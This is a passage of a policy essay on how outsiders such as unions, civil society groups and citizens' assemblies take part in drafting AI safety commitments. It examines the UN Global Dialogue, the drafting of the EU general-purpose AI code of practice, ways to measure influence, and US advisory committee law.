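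For example, suppose a safety text has four possible versions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can turn A into C and B into D, but she can't improve C. Bob can turn A into B and C into D, but he can't improve B. If each starts from a random version, Ann ends up with 3.5 points on average and Bob with 3, so Ann is the better drafter. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 3.5 when they work together, but Ann and Bob together always reach D.

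The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to defend democracy as a way of making good decisions. She argued that nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a new political problem will require, and that including more people is the safest way to include those ways of thinking.

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, replied in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem has almost no content. The proof draws on such a large pool of people that the team of top individuals consists entirely of copies of one person. The random team is large enough to include every type of problem solver, so it obviously wins. Thompson also argued that the computer simulation Hong and Page ran alongside the proof showed the advantages of randomness, not diversity.

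Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) later ran the simulation on different kinds of problem. They found that the random teams' advantage depended on using problems where the value of one solution reveals little about the value of the next. On smoother problems, where skill carries over from one part to another, teams of the best individuals could do better. Testing AI models is probably closer to a smoother problem, because someone who has tested one model well has learned a lot about testing the next.

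A more important limitation here is that Hong and Page's theorem assumes everyone on a team agrees about which solutions are better, while a company and a union may disagree. If the union sees a stricter rule on when to stop training a model as an improvement and the company sees it as an expense, one of them will undo the other's work.

The argument still works without the theorem, as long as some outsiders know particular things the drafters don't. But this version only supports inviting a fairly short list of well-chosen people, so Landemore's case for including everyone needs other support.

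There are few documented cases of outsiders improving an AI safety text. Davies (2026) describes one in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI, which teachers ran with a ready-made toolkit. More than 1,000 students, including some with additional educational needs, gave their views over six weeks. They stressed that schools should protect the relationship between students and teachers, and Davies says this led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools.

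Tim Davies is not an independent judge of the project's success, because he is director of research and practice at Connected by Data, which counts the project among its own work. A student can also improve a standard for classroom software more easily than a threshold for biological risk. Still, all three premises seem to have held: the students knew something about classrooms that the officials had missed, the department had asked them, and it was able to change the text. Finding a similar effect on the White House or Seoul commitments would require comparing earlier drafts with the final wording.

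### Delay, dilution and a change of subject

Consultation takes time, and AI companies keep working in the meantime. Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the UN held six months of consultations and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues note that, according to the UN's scientific panel, AI agents' capacity to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it could have doubled once during the consultations.

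A government can consult much faster than that. The students' discussions ran for six weeks. Eleven weeks passed between the White House's meeting with chief executives in May 2023 and the first commitments, and the Seoul signatories had about nine months to write their frameworks. Both periods were long enough to ask outsiders for comments, except on any details that had to stay secret. A company can also make its promise first and improve it after a consultation.

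A bigger worry is that a large meeting will produce a vague text. More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, took part in the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, but a frontier developer could agree with all four without changing anything it does. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has great promise and wide implications, countries have very unequal resources for developing and governing it, everyone must respect human rights and protect children, and nobody can govern AI alone.

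Civil society was not obviously to blame for this. Any text that 163 delegations can accept is likely to be bland, and parts of the White House commitments were vague even though far fewer parties had to agree. The non-profits in Geneva were often more specific than the co-chairs. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked for minimum standards on how well AI performs for different demographic groups in courts and clinics, and for bans or moratoria on named practices, such as harmful social scoring.

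But the same report covers mineral extraction, farming, journalism and the ownership of data. If officials put all of that into a commitment on frontier AI, they would have little room left for model testing. They would do better to ask each group a narrow question, let a small team write the text, and make the team explain which suggestions it rejected.

People who worry mainly about catastrophe also object that outsiders may care more about bias and jobs, so inviting them could push the worst dangers down the agenda. There is some evidence for this. Davies's submission to the UN lists capacity-building among its four priorities and doesn't raise catastrophic risk. The five coalitions also urged governments to move "beyond technical safety" and carry out social audits and gender impact assessments.

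However, the UN's consultation suggests that governments may be more likely than outsiders to move the discussion away from safety. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsiders don't care about safety, though it doesn't prove that the public fears catastrophe most, since "safety" can mean many things and only interested people write to the UN. The coalitions' proposed bans and moratoria also covered both mass biometric surveillance and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

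So the same people can take both kinds of harm seriously, but officials have limited time, and each new subject takes up some of it. Separate meetings would help, and the US Senate held a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

### Speaking for people who are not there

Most of the people with a claim to take part will never attend, so someone has to speak for them. Groups whose members choose their leaders and can remove them have the clearest mandate to do this. Unions usually work this way, but a freelance translator who isn't a member has no vote on who leads them.

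Most non-profits have no such mandate. A digital rights group normally answers to its board and funders, and the people whose rights it defends can't dismiss its director. Its staff may know those people's problems well from years of handling complaints. That qualifies them to tell officials what they have seen, but it doesn't entitle them to accept a risk on anyone else's behalf. The twelve civil society signatories at Bletchley admitted much the same when they said their views could not stand in for everyone's. A professor has even less of a mandate, because a university appoints her for what she knows, and her students and neighbours have no say.

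An organization that means well still needs a mandate to act for others. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, also in Fung and Gray's book, argue that foundations should give the people they want to help some influence over their decisions. Their example is the Gates Foundation, which gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some people argue that the money had drawn doctors and other health workers away from primary care. An AI non-profit could make a similar mistake if it campaigned for, say, strict age limits on chatbots without asking any teenagers how they use them.

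Even an open meeting can miss many groups. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions to the UN came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Yet the five coalitions thought women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice in Geneva, and they asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas. Before the meeting, Davies had also named data labellers, young people and older people as missing from global discussions of AI.

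Funding can make a speaker less independent. CEIMIA, a non-profit centre in Montreal, published *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report on how to make different countries' AI rules work together. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report, three webinars, three opinion articles and a workshop. Two of the ten advisers worked for Microsoft. The report discloses all this and declares no conflicts of interest.

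A company can influence what governments hear by choosing which research to fund. Google helped fund a team's year of work on compatible rules across countries, which big technology companies want. The same people could have spent that year checking whether companies keep their promises. Nothing suggests that Google changed the findings.

Philanthropic money has a similar effect, even when no AI company is involved. A foundation worried about extinction will tend to fund people who study it, which gives them time to answer consultations that a group of data labellers with no donor may not have. Independent evaluators often depend on companies for access to models, and may hesitate to criticise a company that could withdraw it.

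A government would do better to have everyone it consults disclose their main funders and any special access to models, and to avoid filling the outsiders' seats with groups that share a donor, than to exclude anyone with outside funding. Excluding them would leave mostly people who can afford to work for nothing. Disclosure and a mix of donors matter even more if the government also expects the outsiders to keep its own officials independent of the industry.

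### Citizens chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these difficulties because its members have no organisation to fund and don't need anyone to invite them back. The organisers choose people by lot, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss a question at length and write recommendations.

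Ordinary people can learn enough to take part in technical discussions. In 2023 Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI alongside the Bletchley summit. Over four days, members of the public with no particular experience of AI governance watched webcasts from the summit, questioned experts who had attended, and wrote recommendations. Davies, who led the project, says the recommendations added depth to the summit's discussions. He also cites the Global Citizens' Assembly, in which 100 people chosen by lot from around the world spent more than 40 hours learning before making recommendations for the COP30 climate conference.

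But 100 people can't represent the world in much detail. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 does not reliably show which side most people would take. The sample would contain, on average, fewer than one Kenyan, and almost certainly none of the Kenyans who label data for AI companies, though they have far more at stake in some decisions than most people. An assembly is a good way to find out what level of risk ordinary people would accept after studying the matter, but officials who want to know how AI affects data labellers should ask the labellers themselves.

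The organisers also have a lot of power because they choose the question, the experts and the reading material. Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, think industry could help pay for public deliberation but warn of co-option. They mention a cross-industry dialogue on AI agents that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was planning with thousands of people in the United States and India. An AI company that paid for such an event would probably rather ask the public how agents should behave than whether it should build them.

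### The Citizens' Track

Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) want to make public deliberation a permanent part of international meetings on AI. They argue that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless people across the world help to shape it. They published their white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, on 6 July 2026, the day the UN Global Dialogue opened.

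Under Davies's plan, local groups would hold community assemblies on AI in many countries. International meetings would then create "docking points", where officials have to hear the results and respond to them. A docking point could be a speaking slot, a chance to influence the agenda or a live video link through which citizens question experts. Davies also wants a transnational assembly, and a role for affected communities in checking whether governments and companies keep their commitments. Ordinary assemblies usually can't do this checking because they break up after they report.

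The campaign has compiled a case book to show that this is feasible. It covers over 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN this* (2026). Many people will evidently discuss AI when asked, but these figures don't measure how often anyone in power changed a decision as a result. Davies and Colom acknowledge that an earlier review of more than 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes to AI found mixed quality and gaps on marginalised groups.

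The campaign remained on the margins in Geneva, where it launched the white paper at a breakfast side event. The UN had planned to pair a government co-chair with one from a field such as academia or civil society for the main thematic sessions, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. The co-chairs' four areas of agreement included working with more stakeholders, but not a permanent place for citizens.

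A place at the Dialogue might not have given citizens much influence. Aneja and Gupta say the UN has no authority to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments. The United States attended only at working level, and a White House adviser spoke there, although Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent. The Dialogue may not last. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it currently has no mandate to meet after that, according to participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

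The campaign faces the same questions about mandate and money as other non-profits. Nobody elected it, though its website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about 30 supporting organisations, including groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. Its initial funding came from the University of Sheffield, the Swiss foreign ministry, a funder called AI Collaborative and PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI. Switzerland will host the next AI summit in 2027, so its government has an interest in a successful event with visible public support. Connected by Data (2026) reported that the next stage had no dedicated budget at the end of July, although the aim was to have hundreds of community assemblies feed into the next Dialogue.

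Those assemblies may also be less representative than the word suggests. The campaign expects local groups to organise many of them, and a group that can't afford to recruit people by lot will probably hold an open meeting. Such meetings tend to attract people with a free evening and an existing interest in AI. Hundreds of them could still turn up problems that officials in Geneva have never heard of, but they would be a poor guide to how much risk the wider public would accept.

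## The difference between attending and having a say

Even a perfectly representative assembly will change nothing if officials are free to ignore it. Outsiders can have roughly five degrees of influence over a text such as a safety commitment:

1. Being informed: officials tell them what the text will say.
2. Being heard: they can tell officials what they think of it.
3. Being answered: officials also explain what they did with the suggestions, and why.
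4. Drafting: they write part of the text or negotiate its wording.
5. Holding a vote or veto: the text fails if enough of them vote against it or, with a veto, if even one objects.

American officials met union and civil rights leaders in the summer of 2023 and heard their views, but each company could refuse any promise because nobody could make it sign.

### The ladder and the cube

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, published the best-known scale of influence in 1969. American cities were then consulting poor neighbourhoods about plans to rebuild them, and she thought much of this was empty. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or treat their complaints as the problem to cure. She called the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation)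 tokenism. In placation, officials give a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where the other members can outvote them. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents negotiate with officials as partners, have the main say over a programme, or run it themselves.

The ladder measures how much power people have over the result, not who they are, so a consultation with ten landlords could be on the same rung as one with ten thousand tenants. It also implies that higher is better, but few people would want a citizens' group to control how a company protects its model weights.

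The political scientist Archon Fung made a similar objection in 2006 and suggested describing a process along three dimensions, which form a cube:

- who takes part, from officials and experts to anyone who turns up;
- how they communicate and decide, from listening in silence to bargaining or deliberating together;
- how much authority they have, from none to direct control of the decision.

A citizens' assembly usually involves a lot of deliberation but gives participants little authority. The ladder would put it on the same rung as an online survey, while the cube distinguishes the two by how much participants deliberate.

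Companies and researchers who consult people about AI systems seldom give them much authority. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) cites a review of 80 research articles on software projects that involved stakeholders. Most of the projects gave stakeholders no power over the core objectives. Kallina's team also surveyed 130 people who build AI commercially, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies consult people mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers.

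### Consultation for appearance

A consultation serves only appearance if the organisers would have produced the same text whatever people told them. An honest consultation can still end with officials rejecting most of the advice, so rejection alone proves nothing. Outsiders can't see what officials would have done otherwise, but they can look for signs:

- officials settle the main points before they ask anyone;
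- participants get the text too late to study it;
- participants can't find out who else is taking part;
- officials hold separate meetings and publish no record of them;
- nobody explains why suggestions failed.

*Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a study of how EU institutions could work with civil society, recommends that organisers explain what a consultation is for and how it relates to the larger decision. Without that explanation, participants can't tell whether officials ignored them or the question was never open. Still, none of these signs is conclusive, because an overworked office can also send documents late.

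### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI is a good test because its organisers invited far more people than the White House did and published successive drafts. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, must encourage and facilitate codes of practice on subjects including transparency, copyright and systemic risk, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

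The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024 and held an online opening meeting on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants. The participants included model developers, companies that build on other firms' models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office divided the work among four groups and appointed independent experts to lead them.

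These thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley that called for enforceable rules, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) says the chairs also drew on nearly 430 written submissions to an earlier public consultation.

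Each round of drafting went much the same way. The chairs published a draft, participants commented in writing, and the working groups met online. At the meetings on the first draft, participants could comment aloud, question the chairs and answer their polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers, the companies whose models the code would cover, and then wrote the next draft. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that suggestions they had accepted so far might not remain in the final code.

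So most participants were heard and could see from the published drafts what had changed, but they did not draft anything. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the final version "co-designed by AI stakeholders" when it appeared. That description fits the thirteen chairs but overstates everyone else's role.

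The official closing message to participants, republished by the picture agencies' trade body CEPIC, lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings open to all categories of stakeholder, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. The response forms give a better idea of how many people stayed involved. A researcher who requested them from the Commission in December 2025, through the transparency website AsktheEU, listed about 354 forms on the first draft. That is roughly one for every three people at the opening meeting, though colleagues may have shared a form. Between the second and third drafts, the number of general forms fell from about 229 to 158, and the number on risk assessment from about 150 to 107. Some participants may have had nothing to add, and others may have given up.

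### What happened to discrimination

Following one disputed point through the drafts shows most clearly whose comments mattered. The code had to specify which systemic risks a provider must assess, and participants disagreed about whether to include discrimination.

| Version | Published | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | One of six systemic risks to assess |
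| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Still a systemic risk, but the draft adds a separate list of optional risks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Moved to the optional list |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, though signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the other five risks in the first draft: cyber offences; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; and large-scale manipulation. The final code also drops automated AI research as a separate item, so the chairs did not remove only the risks that rights groups cared about.

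Rights groups wanted a broader duty on discrimination. CDT (2024) asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the first draft. It argued that "large-scale" could lead providers to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. It also thought "illegal" was too narrow, because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models.

Google and Microsoft argued in confidential papers, using identical wording, that discrimination should be among the optional risks, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl. The companies had sent the papers to national governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, one of the two bodies that would have to approve the code. The third draft made this change, requiring providers to assess discrimination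 only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

That sequence suggests that the companies won, but it doesn't prove their papers caused the change. The chairs may have changed their minds about the law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the new list to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it. A chair could sincerely hold that view, since even a weak model can discriminate. CDT replied that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

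In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament also complained to Virkkunen that the drafts were rewriting a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. They called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The legislators had no vote on the code, which spelled out what companies should do under the Act they had voted on.

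Civil society groups that had taken part protested too. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) argues that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks throughout a model's life, even when someone else is also legally required to assess them. The final code partly addressed these critics' concerns by telling signatories to consider fundamental rights. The protests may have helped, but the evidence for that is no stronger than the evidence that Google and Microsoft changed the third draft.

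### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained mainly about access. They said technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", chiefly because of the provider workshops. The companies invited included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but the campaigners' sources said other participants never got them.

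Everyone else was mostly limited to crowded online meetings. According to the investigation, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. Van der Geest said there was no chat, so people could respond to a speaker only with emojis. The Commission's account is more favorable and describes spoken comments and polls, but the two accounts could both be true if only a few people got a speaking slot. Participants sometimes had to apply for a slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

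Participants also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His second claim is hard to accept because, by the Commission's own account, providers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings, as the code was mainly addressed to them. The chairs had written in the first draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

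The Commission had a decent reason to meet providers separately. Providers know what their models can do and which tests they could run, and they might not discuss security in front of a thousand people. The Commission had less excuse for withholding the minutes or for leaving the civil society workshop until the end.

Some in industry thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that members of civil society led the working groups, and called the code overly prescriptive. Google was right about the headcount, which shows how poorly a headcount measures influence. Not every outsider was dissatisfied. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025),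 the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the openness it had seen.

The two campaign groups then prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, the French firm Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before they reached the chairs. If so, a firm with commercial ties to Microsoft may have influenced how the chairs saw criticism of Microsoft's position. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, cautioned that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

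Some companies apparently still had private access near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and saw the latest text when others could not. This is an opinion article, but Nemitz had until recently been a senior Commission official. Nemitz and Oueslati also blamed the Commission for measuring success by company signatures, because any company could then demand changes by threatening not to sign.

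That threat worked like an informal veto. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the big companies did not sign. Rights groups could also threaten to leave, and Reporters Without Borders did leave, but the Commission could finish the code without them. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker if they left, though they also worried that their presence would make the code look more legitimate.

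### Who signed, and where the code stands

The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI signed as well. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

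Meta refused to sign, objecting that the requirements went beyond the Act. It had said in February 2025, before the third draft appeared, that it would not sign. Removing discrimination from the compulsory list didn't change its decision, so if the chairs weakened the text to get Meta's signature, they failed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and those rules bind Meta as much as the companies that signed the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories still have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

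Outsiders now have some ways to take part in enforcement. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a complaints tool for individuals and organisations, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and an anonymous one for whistleblowers. A rights group that lost the argument over the code's wording could use the first of these to report a provider, but only for breaking the Act, not to complain that the code should have been stricter.

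The code may be less strict than the Act on at least one point. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the code allegedly allows exemptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The Ombudswoman opened the inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained about energy use, and she has asked the Commission to clarify its guidance.

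The chairs always meant the code to serve only until formal European technical standards were in place. Civil society could have less influence over those standards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the committee developing standards under the AI Act draws its members largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups can join, but many lack the money or don't know they're allowed to.

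### How to measure influence

The dispute over discrimination shows why influence is hard to measure. A researcher can compare what people asked for with what the final text says, but a match might be a coincidence. Across enough comments and rules, the comparison still gives a rough idea of how often consultation could have made a difference.

*DOCKET* (2026) examines whether public comments influenced American federal regulations, on which agencies must invite such comments. A language model classified 1,000 cases in which a comment, a proposed provision and a final provision dealt with related matters. In 13.8% of the cases, the final rule used specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the concern in its own words. It rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and the remaining 35.0% showed no sign of influence. A human annotator confirmed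 that the wording came from the comment in 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing.

In final rules, the agency borrowed commenters' wording in 26.0% of cases where it added a provision, compared with 10.8% where it amended an existing one. If AI safety texts work the same way, outsiders may have a better chance of adding a missing subject to a commitment than of changing a sentence the drafters have already written. But shared wording can be a misleading measure of influence, since several people may have proposed the same phrase, and comparing wording would miss a company that got its way in a private meeting.

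Another test is whether officials give reasons for what they reject. For example, an expert group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. The final report summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it, so respondents did get an answer. However, it does not attribute the comments, so a reader can't check whether companies fared better than charities.

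An agency can respond to a comment without changing its rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Love of 854 American federal rules. In about two thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court. These responses give commenters a reason for the decision, which has some value, but a government could answer every comment and still be consulting for appearance's sake.

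Counting can also leave out ordinary people. Tran's team studied the evidence cited in comments on 40 American government requests about AI. To focus on substantial documents, they excluded 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals. That makes sense in a study of citations, but a government that used the same filter to decide which comments to answer would ignore most of the public.

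The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compares 135 countries and jurisdictions. One of its 38 indicators measures government mechanisms for including civil society in AI policy. Local researchers look for public evidence of three things: whether the government consulted civil society groups when it drafted its national AI policy, whether the policy provides for them to take part or exercise oversight later, and whether any such mechanism is operating. They also check whether the policy covers diversity, accountability and resources for participation. If the policy is still a draft, its provisions for later participation count for half.

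This indicator is better than an attendance list because it measures whether civil society has a role after the policy is finished. But Adeleke and colleagues measure whether mechanisms exist, not how well they work, so the indicator can't distinguish a consultation that rewrote a policy from one that changed nothing. It also has little effect on a country's ranking. Civil society engagement makes up 10% of the score in each of five equally weighted areas, and this is the only civil society indicator in its area, so it contributes just 2% of the total score before penalties.

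## Negotiations and texts closed to outsiders

People who commented on the EU's code could read each draft and see what had changed. The White House gave outsiders much less access to the two sets of voluntary rules for frontier AI that it produced in 2026. The administration has refused to publish one, a framework for reviewing new models before release. President Trump posted the other, a one-page safety accord, on social media after six companies had signed it.

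### What a government can close

Critics may call a process secret when officials close the meeting, the list of participants, the text, or the evidence behind the text. A government can close some of these and open others. The Senate kept the press out of its AI Insight Forums, but the guest lists are public. The European Commission published every draft of its code but did not give one participant the full list of other participants.

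An outsider who wants to check whether a company has kept a promise needs the text of the promise, and probably evidence such as test results. If she suspects that one company had too much influence, she needs the participant list and the earlier drafts. Opening the meeting is usually less important, because a good record of who came and what changed afterwards provides most of the same information.

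### Reasons for secrecy

Officials' best case for secrecy concerns tests, because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may describe real weaknesses that a hostile government could learn from. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this, but argues that officials could protect such details with narrow restrictions and still publish their definitions and criteria.

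Congress similarly passes a public law to authorise spy agencies' work and puts the sums of money in a classified annex. An AI framework could likewise state in public who submits a model, when, and under what safeguards, and put the test questions in an annex.

Some outsiders could read the annex too, if officials gave them security clearances. Since 2015 the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has had a panel of cleared outside lawyers, who can argue for privacy in cases the public never sees. A similar panel for AI might include an academic who designs tests, a union official and someone from a civil liberties group. The government would still choose whom to clear, and the union official couldn't tell her members what she had read. But the panel could tell the government that a safeguard for workers was missing or that a test was useless.

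Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a developer will be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model if a rival might learn how it works. This is a good reason to keep each submission confidential, but a poor one for hiding the rules on submissions, which apply to everyone. Hiding the rules can itself distort competition, because companies that officials have briefed can plan around the rules while others can't. Stan (2026) makes this complaint about the 2026 framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

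Another argument for closed negotiations is that people are more candid in private. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in 2004 that negotiators who bargain in public have a reason to take extreme positions, because they want to look loyal to the people they represent. Similarly, a company might admit a security failure to an official but not in front of reporters. But candour only requires the meeting itself to be closed, so officials can still publish the guest list, a summary that doesn't say who said what, and the final text.

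Finally, drafting in secret saves time. The White House had 60 days to write its framework, and a public consultation would have used up much of that. But publishing a finished document takes only an afternoon, and the White House could have invited comments after the framework took effect, as American agencies sometimes do with urgent regulations.

### The advisory committee law

The United States already has a law about private advice to government. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industry groups were advising agencies behind closed doors. The act applies when Congress, the president or an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders in order to get the group's advice. Its main rules are that:

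- the members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented";
- no special interest, and no official who appoints the members, may have inappropriate influence over the advice;
- the committee must announce its meetings, and the public may attend and submit statements;
- the committee must keep detailed minutes and make its papers available.

Under the act, an agency can close all or part of a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, the two strongest arguments for secrecy, but an official has to give the reasons for each closure in writing.

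The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) works under these rules. The public minutes of its April 2024 meeting list 28 members, including Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD (PCAST, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2024). A year earlier, the council had invited public comments on generative AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, asked the members to read the complaint about OpenAI that it had filed with the Federal Trade Commission (CAIDP, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, 2023). The National AI Advisory Committee (2025), another federal body, drew its experts from companies, universities, non-profits and civil society.

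The rule that committees must be balanced is hard to enforce. In the 1980s a consumer group complained that a federal committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. It lost in the appeals court in Washington in 1989, where one judge thought courts had no workable way to decide what balance required. The rules on open meetings and papers are easier to enforce, because a judge can tell whether an agency held a meeting without announcing it.

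Officials can also stay outside the act altogether, in several ways:

- They can form a group whose members all work for the federal government.
- They can ask each guest for an individual opinion and never seek advice from the group as a whole.
- They can hold a meeting to exchange information or negotiate, with no committee involved.

The CIA and the Federal Reserve are exempt, and the director of national intelligence can exempt his own office's committees on national security grounds.

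A dispute over energy policy shows how broad the first exception is. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force of officials that met with energy companies. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, argued that lobbyists had participated so fully that they were in effect members. In 2005 the same appeals court held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. A company can therefore attend every meeting and suggest much of the text without making the group subject to the act.

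The best-known case about AI had the opposite outcome. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, sued it in 2019. In *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Judge Trevor McFadden first ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets people request government records.

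The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this in June 2020 and held that the commission had to obey both laws. The advisory committee law also opens meetings to the public, whereas FOIA only helps people who request particular records and wait for an answer. The commission began holding public meetings that summer.

EPIC won because Congress had created a standing body with outside members to give advice. In the White House's AI work in 2026, by contrast, companies mostly commented on a text or signed one, and the only new body consisted of officials. A court would probably treat the signatories to a voluntary accord as parties to an agreement, not as members of a committee, even though each company arguably had a veto because it could refuse to sign. The act therefore offers outsiders little help with negotiations like these.

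### The review framework of June 2026

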